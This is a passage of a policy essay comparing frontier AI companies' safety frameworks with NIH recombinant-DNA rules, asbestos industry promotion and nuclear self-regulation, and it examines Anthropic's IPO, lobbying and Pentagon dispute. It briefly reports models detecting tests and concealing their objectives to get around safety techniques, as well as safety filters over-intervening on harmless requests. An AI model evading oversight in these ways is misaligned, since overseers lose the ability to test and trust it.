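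A clean record doesn't refute this objection, because people can reasonably complain about a risk imposed on them even if it never hurts them. The NIH did respond to it. From 1978, it required at least 6 of the 25 voting members of its advisory committee to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local safety committee also had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The Cambridge board had gone further by giving the decision to people with no stake in the research, and it had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists.

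### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, more than 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organizers, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting there in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, or as a self-serving attempt to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 2025).

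This time the organizers put biological weapons on the agenda, along with the combination of AI and biotechnology. AI can speed up the analysis of genetic data and help researchers track diseases, but it could also help people misuse biology. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, warns that hostile governments or groups could weaponize new biotechnologies, with AI making the danger much greater. The discussion therefore mostly treated AI as a tool that changes biological risk, and didn't try to settle how fast developers should build more capable models.

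Participants in the larger, more varied 2025 meeting also found it harder to reach a single conclusion. According to Inf'OGM (2025), a French site critical of genetic engineering, they failed to produce a joint statement. Instead, they wrote separate "entreaties", each of which needed endorsements from at least 10% of attendees (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, 2025). The 1975 organizers got agreement in four days partly by limiting who came and what they could discuss. An AI meeting that included the public, rival companies and military uses would probably be more like the 2025 meeting.

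### What carries over to AI

The polyoma team could choose a dangerous case, test it on mice inside a high-containment laboratory, and get a result that applied to many other experiments. AI developers also run tests in isolated environments, but the break-in at Hugging Face began in one of them. A model, unlike a virus, may also detect that it is being tested.

The biological evidence also stayed relevant for longer. K-12 was essentially the same organism in 1982 as in 1975, so each year of experience strengthened the case for its safety. AI developers replace their models every few months, so years of safe use are much weaker evidence that the next model is safe. In this respect, AI resembles the riskier recombinant research, in which each new organism may need its own assessment.

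The NIH began with strict rules when it knew least and loosened them as the estimated danger fell. AI companies have tightened some safeguards, such as Anthropic's biological weapons filters and OpenAI's compulsory monitoring, as their models became more capable. Tightening them is consistent with the Asilomar principle of matching containment to risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is falling. If a new model makes a successful attack four times as likely and better safeguards cut that chance in half, the risk still doubles.

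AI companies have seldom had evidence like the K-12 studies when they loosened their rules. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because careless rivals might get ahead. EMBO's biologists also worried about rivals, but they could point to experiments suggesting that the danger was smaller than people had thought. A scaling policy could follow their example by starting with a strict requirement and specifying which test results would justify relaxing it.

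Enforcement is a bigger difference. The NIH guidelines were mandatory for institutions that received NIH money, so a university that ignored them could lose its grants. Frontier AI developers rely mostly on private money, so they more closely resemble the drug companies that could choose whether to register in 1980. In October 2026 the virologist Angela Rasmussen contrasted her field's rules with the AI industry's recent containment failures (Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*). She wrote that people who work with viruses must obey institutional, local and federal rules and aren't allowed to take catastrophic risks.

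AI companies wouldn't have to wait for better science to copy the NIH's procedure for changing its rules. From December 1978, anyone could propose a revision. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, where its advisers considered public comments and voted on a recommendation. The NIH still revised its guidelines several times a year, which suggests that a notice period needn't stop a company from correcting its rules quickly.

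## How safety rules are used to recruit, sell and lobby

The NIH gained little by looking careful because it had no product to sell, but companies with a hazardous product can gain a great deal. Asbestos producers left unusually good records of what they said publicly and what they thought privately.

### Safe use as a sales argument

In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its rival Johns-Manville that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they would be. The lawyer agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible. Their letters became public through lawsuits in the late 1970s. By then the industry could no longer rely on silence and was paying for public relations. British producers had set up an Asbestos Information Committee in 1967, and North American producers had set up an Asbestos Information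 Association in 1970. In 1973 the association's executive secretary, Matthew Swetonic, told textile makers it was good news that very few people had been paying attention to press reports about asbestos and health.

The Canadian government, Quebec and the asbestos industry founded the Asbestos Institute in Montreal in 1984, and the federal government contributed about C$20 million over the next quarter-century. The institute, later renamed the Chrysotile Institute, promoted the controlled use of white asbestos. It published guides and trained people in importing countries, but it also campaigned against foreign bans. By the 2000s, Canada exported nearly all the asbestos it mined.

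Under the Rotterdam Convention, countries that export a listed substance must tell buyers about its dangers and respect a government's decision to refuse it. In 2006, as governments considered listing white asbestos, a senior official at Health Canada wrote in a letter that the department would prefer to list it, because informing buyers was consistent with controlled use. Canada opposed the listing anyway, opposed it again in 2011, the year the letter became public, and stopped only in 2012. If the government had mainly wanted people to handle asbestos safely, it should have welcomed the warnings, so its opposition makes much more sense as a way to protect sales.

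### Reassurance about reactors

After Three Mile Island, American utilities and equipment makers funded a Committee for Energy Awareness, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising in the early 1980s. The ads presented nuclear power as safe and clean, and as a way to use less foreign oil.

Internal documents from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were less reassuring. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, suggested that the agency discourage a type of containment that is smaller and cheaper because it uses water to condense the steam from an accident. Joseph Hendrie, a colleague who later chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found the idea attractive but warned that reversing the AEC's policy of accepting the design "could well be the end of nuclear power". The AEC kept accepting it, and the reactors that melted down at Fukushima had containments of this type.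 The exchange shows an official treating the industry's survival as a reason not to pursue a safety concern, though it doesn't prove that the design was too dangerous to license.

Utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, largely because another accident at any plant could ruin them all. The institute inspects its members' plants and keeps the ratings confidential. After the NRC shut down Peach Bottom because operators were sleeping on duty, the institute told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's president resigned within weeks. In this case, the industry's concern for its reputation made the safety body stricter.

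### Recruiting and the race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on safety being good advertising. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

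If this works as Amodei describes, a safety practice spreads because Anthropic gains from it. But he is describing his own company's influence, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that copied one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published scaling policies after Anthropic, which fits his account but also fits the simpler explanation that governments were asking every large developer for one.

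Competition for these recruits also favors practices that a job candidate can see. A candidate can read a scaling policy in an evening but can't easily find out how well a company protects its model weights. Companies would therefore have a stronger reason to publish a good policy than to improve their security.

Safety has helped Anthropic to hire. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. What attracts people now is less clear. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (NPR, 2026) reports that the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity. That averages about $44 million each, though it is surely distributed very unevenly. A candidate who cites safety when turning down a rival may also have been influenced by the difference in pay and equity.

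### What investors were told

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and listed its shares on November 19, raising a record $81.3 billion. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The cover also says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most of the board. It doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, so investors would have to look elsewhere to learn what might make the company stop.

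Those governance protections are weaker than they appear. NPR reports that the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the public benefit pledge also leaves the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Still, the pledge has some legal force, unlike the "Don't Be Evil" motto in Google's 2004 prospectus.

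The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 are much blunter than most advertising. The risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes passages in which Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and implement safety measures. In the same passages, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

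Such candor is partly self-protection, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to argue that the company hid a danger it described at length. The industrialists who wanted dust standards in 1935 were also thinking about lawsuits, in their case from injured workers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

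Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplayed both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. He also reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A month later, Amodei called for a legal limit on full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the law binds everyone, but investors were putting money into research that Amodei wanted Congress to restrain.

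### The market's reaction to a delay

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Investors haven't seen that test yet, but when Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had put off training its next model, its shares rose roughly 7% at the opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

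With the company worth around $1 trillion, that is about $70 billion. The essay's guess that a pause would cost $2 billion a day implies a loss of $84 billion over six weeks. Tallarita had also expected the share price to fall after safety decisions that hurt profits.

One morning's trading can't show that investors like delays. Anthropic's value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion in the nine days after the listing, so a 7% rise was small by comparison. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that it had something powerful. Still, the rise weakens the argument that Anthropic showed its sincerity by making a sacrifice, although it couldn't have known beforehand how shareholders would react.

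### What business customers want

Fortune reports that Anthropic found what Amodei calls "synergies" between safety work and the trust and reliability that businesses value. An information sheet from Anthropic also presents its research on safety and the inner workings of models as a way to ensure that AI remains a reliable tool for enterprises. The video for investors on Anthropic's listing website includes a chapter on frontier and safety research, alongside chapters on customers such as the insurer AIG.

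Reliability and protection from catastrophe overlap, but they are different products. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak its data. It gains almost nothing from a filter that stops someone else from making a biological weapon, and it is worse off whenever that filter blocks one of its own harmless requests.

In September 2026, Anthropic told customers that updated versions of its models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Meanwhile, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compares the two announcements.

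A safety filter can intervene less often without weakening protection. Suppose a filter steps in 1,000 times, and 990 of those requests are harmless. The company could eliminate 850 interventions on harmless requests and still block all ten dangerous ones. It could also eliminate 845 interventions on harmless requests and miss five attacks, and customers would see the same improvement. Supporting a claim about safety would also require the rate of missed attacks, which customers have much less reason to ask for.

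### Lobbying with a framework

Companies have cited their voluntary commitments both to support laws and to ask for exemptions from them. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. Anthropic asked for major changes in July. After the legislature made some of them, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and that the safety protocols it required resembled the frameworks Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. The statement in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill is therefore incomplete. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Newsom vetoed the bill.

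Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 on similar grounds, saying that it would formalize practices leading developers already followed and keep competition from eroding them. The argument was reasonable, but it also suited Anthropic, because the law would require few changes from the company and might require more from less careful rivals.

OpenAI cited voluntary commitments when seeking relief from state law. In August 2025 it asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Earlier that year it had proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google also asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI's requests are the clearest AI evidence for the legitimation charge, because the company was offering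 voluntary cooperation in place of legal duties. But California didn't grant the general exemption, so the requests are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of what voluntary commitments achieved.

AI companies' positions on New York's RAISE Act were less predictable. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticized the bill's penalties as a risk to smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law after Governor Hochul negotiated a weaker version.

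Lobbying totals are weak evidence of how companies use safety rules, because they cover every subject a company lobbies on. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying and Google's parent company more than $10 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election spending is easier to connect to AI rules. Leading the Future, a political group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

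Anthropic has also been promoting its own federal bill. Lansing cites a Politico report that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation. But a government power to block releases would take a decision away from Anthropic. SB 53 already uses 50 deaths or serious injuries in its definition of catastrophic risk, though the figure does look callous by itself. The word "imminent" seems the bigger problem, because officials can rarely show that a catastrophe is about to happen.

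### Positions that cost money

Anthropic told investors that the rules it advocates could raise its costs and slow its growth relative to competitors, and that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny. These are predictable drawbacks of openness, but its dispute with the Pentagon cost it much more.

Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to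 rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the fight could significantly harm its reputation however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections.

A company that cared about safety only as a selling point would probably have settled. Defying the Pentagon may have attracted some recruits and customers, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on them to make up for a federal ban. The dispute is good evidence that the company will accept losses for some of its principles. It's much weaker evidence that Anthropic would do the same for its scaling policy, because none of the policy's four thresholds covers surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment in the same month that it defied the Pentagon.

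### The safety movement's break with Anthropic

By November 2026, Anthropic was losing its reputation for safety among some of the people who knew the subject best. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns.

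The company replied that it had tried to show that careful development could succeed commercially, and to make AI companies compete on safety. Adler's remark is secondhand and doesn't show how common the view is. But the critics' main complaint, that Anthropic has pushed the whole industry toward recursive self-improvement, doesn't depend on whether the company follows its own policy.

Some safety researchers who were once Anthropic's allies have broken with it and no longer trust it, even though it has published more about its risks than most developers. This suggests that a scaling policy doesn't reliably reassure people. But the researchers' protest did not stop investors from buying a record dollar value of shares. A policy could legitimize expansion without convincing any safety researchers, provided that it reassured investors, customers and legislators.

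### Promotional use and promotional purpose

A company that profits from a safety rule has used it for promotion, but that doesn't show that promotion was the rule's purpose or that the rule has no effect. If benefiting the company discredited a rule, only rules that companies had no reason to adopt would be credible. Nuclear utilities wanted to protect their reputation, but the institute they founded still helped to remove a negligent company's president.

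Cases where promoting the product conflicts with following the rule provide better evidence. Canada faced this conflict over the Rotterdam Convention and chose sales. Anthropic would face it if a Risk Report were alarming enough to drive away customers, or if a delay would lose it a large contract.

Outsiders can also compare what a company claims with what its rule requires. Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to NPR. The scaling policy in force that day required a delay in only two narrow situations, both of which depended on what competitors were doing. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that there was "no assurance" its safeguards would be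 adequate.

Lawyers put "no assurance" into nearly every prospectus, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The difference between what Amodei promised in his speech and what the policy requires is harder to excuse. Eleven days later he announced the training delay, which was consistent with his promise, but a company can keep a promise for a while without being bound by it. Anthropic could write the promise into its policy. That would give it an even stronger claim to make to recruits and customers, who could check whether it was true.
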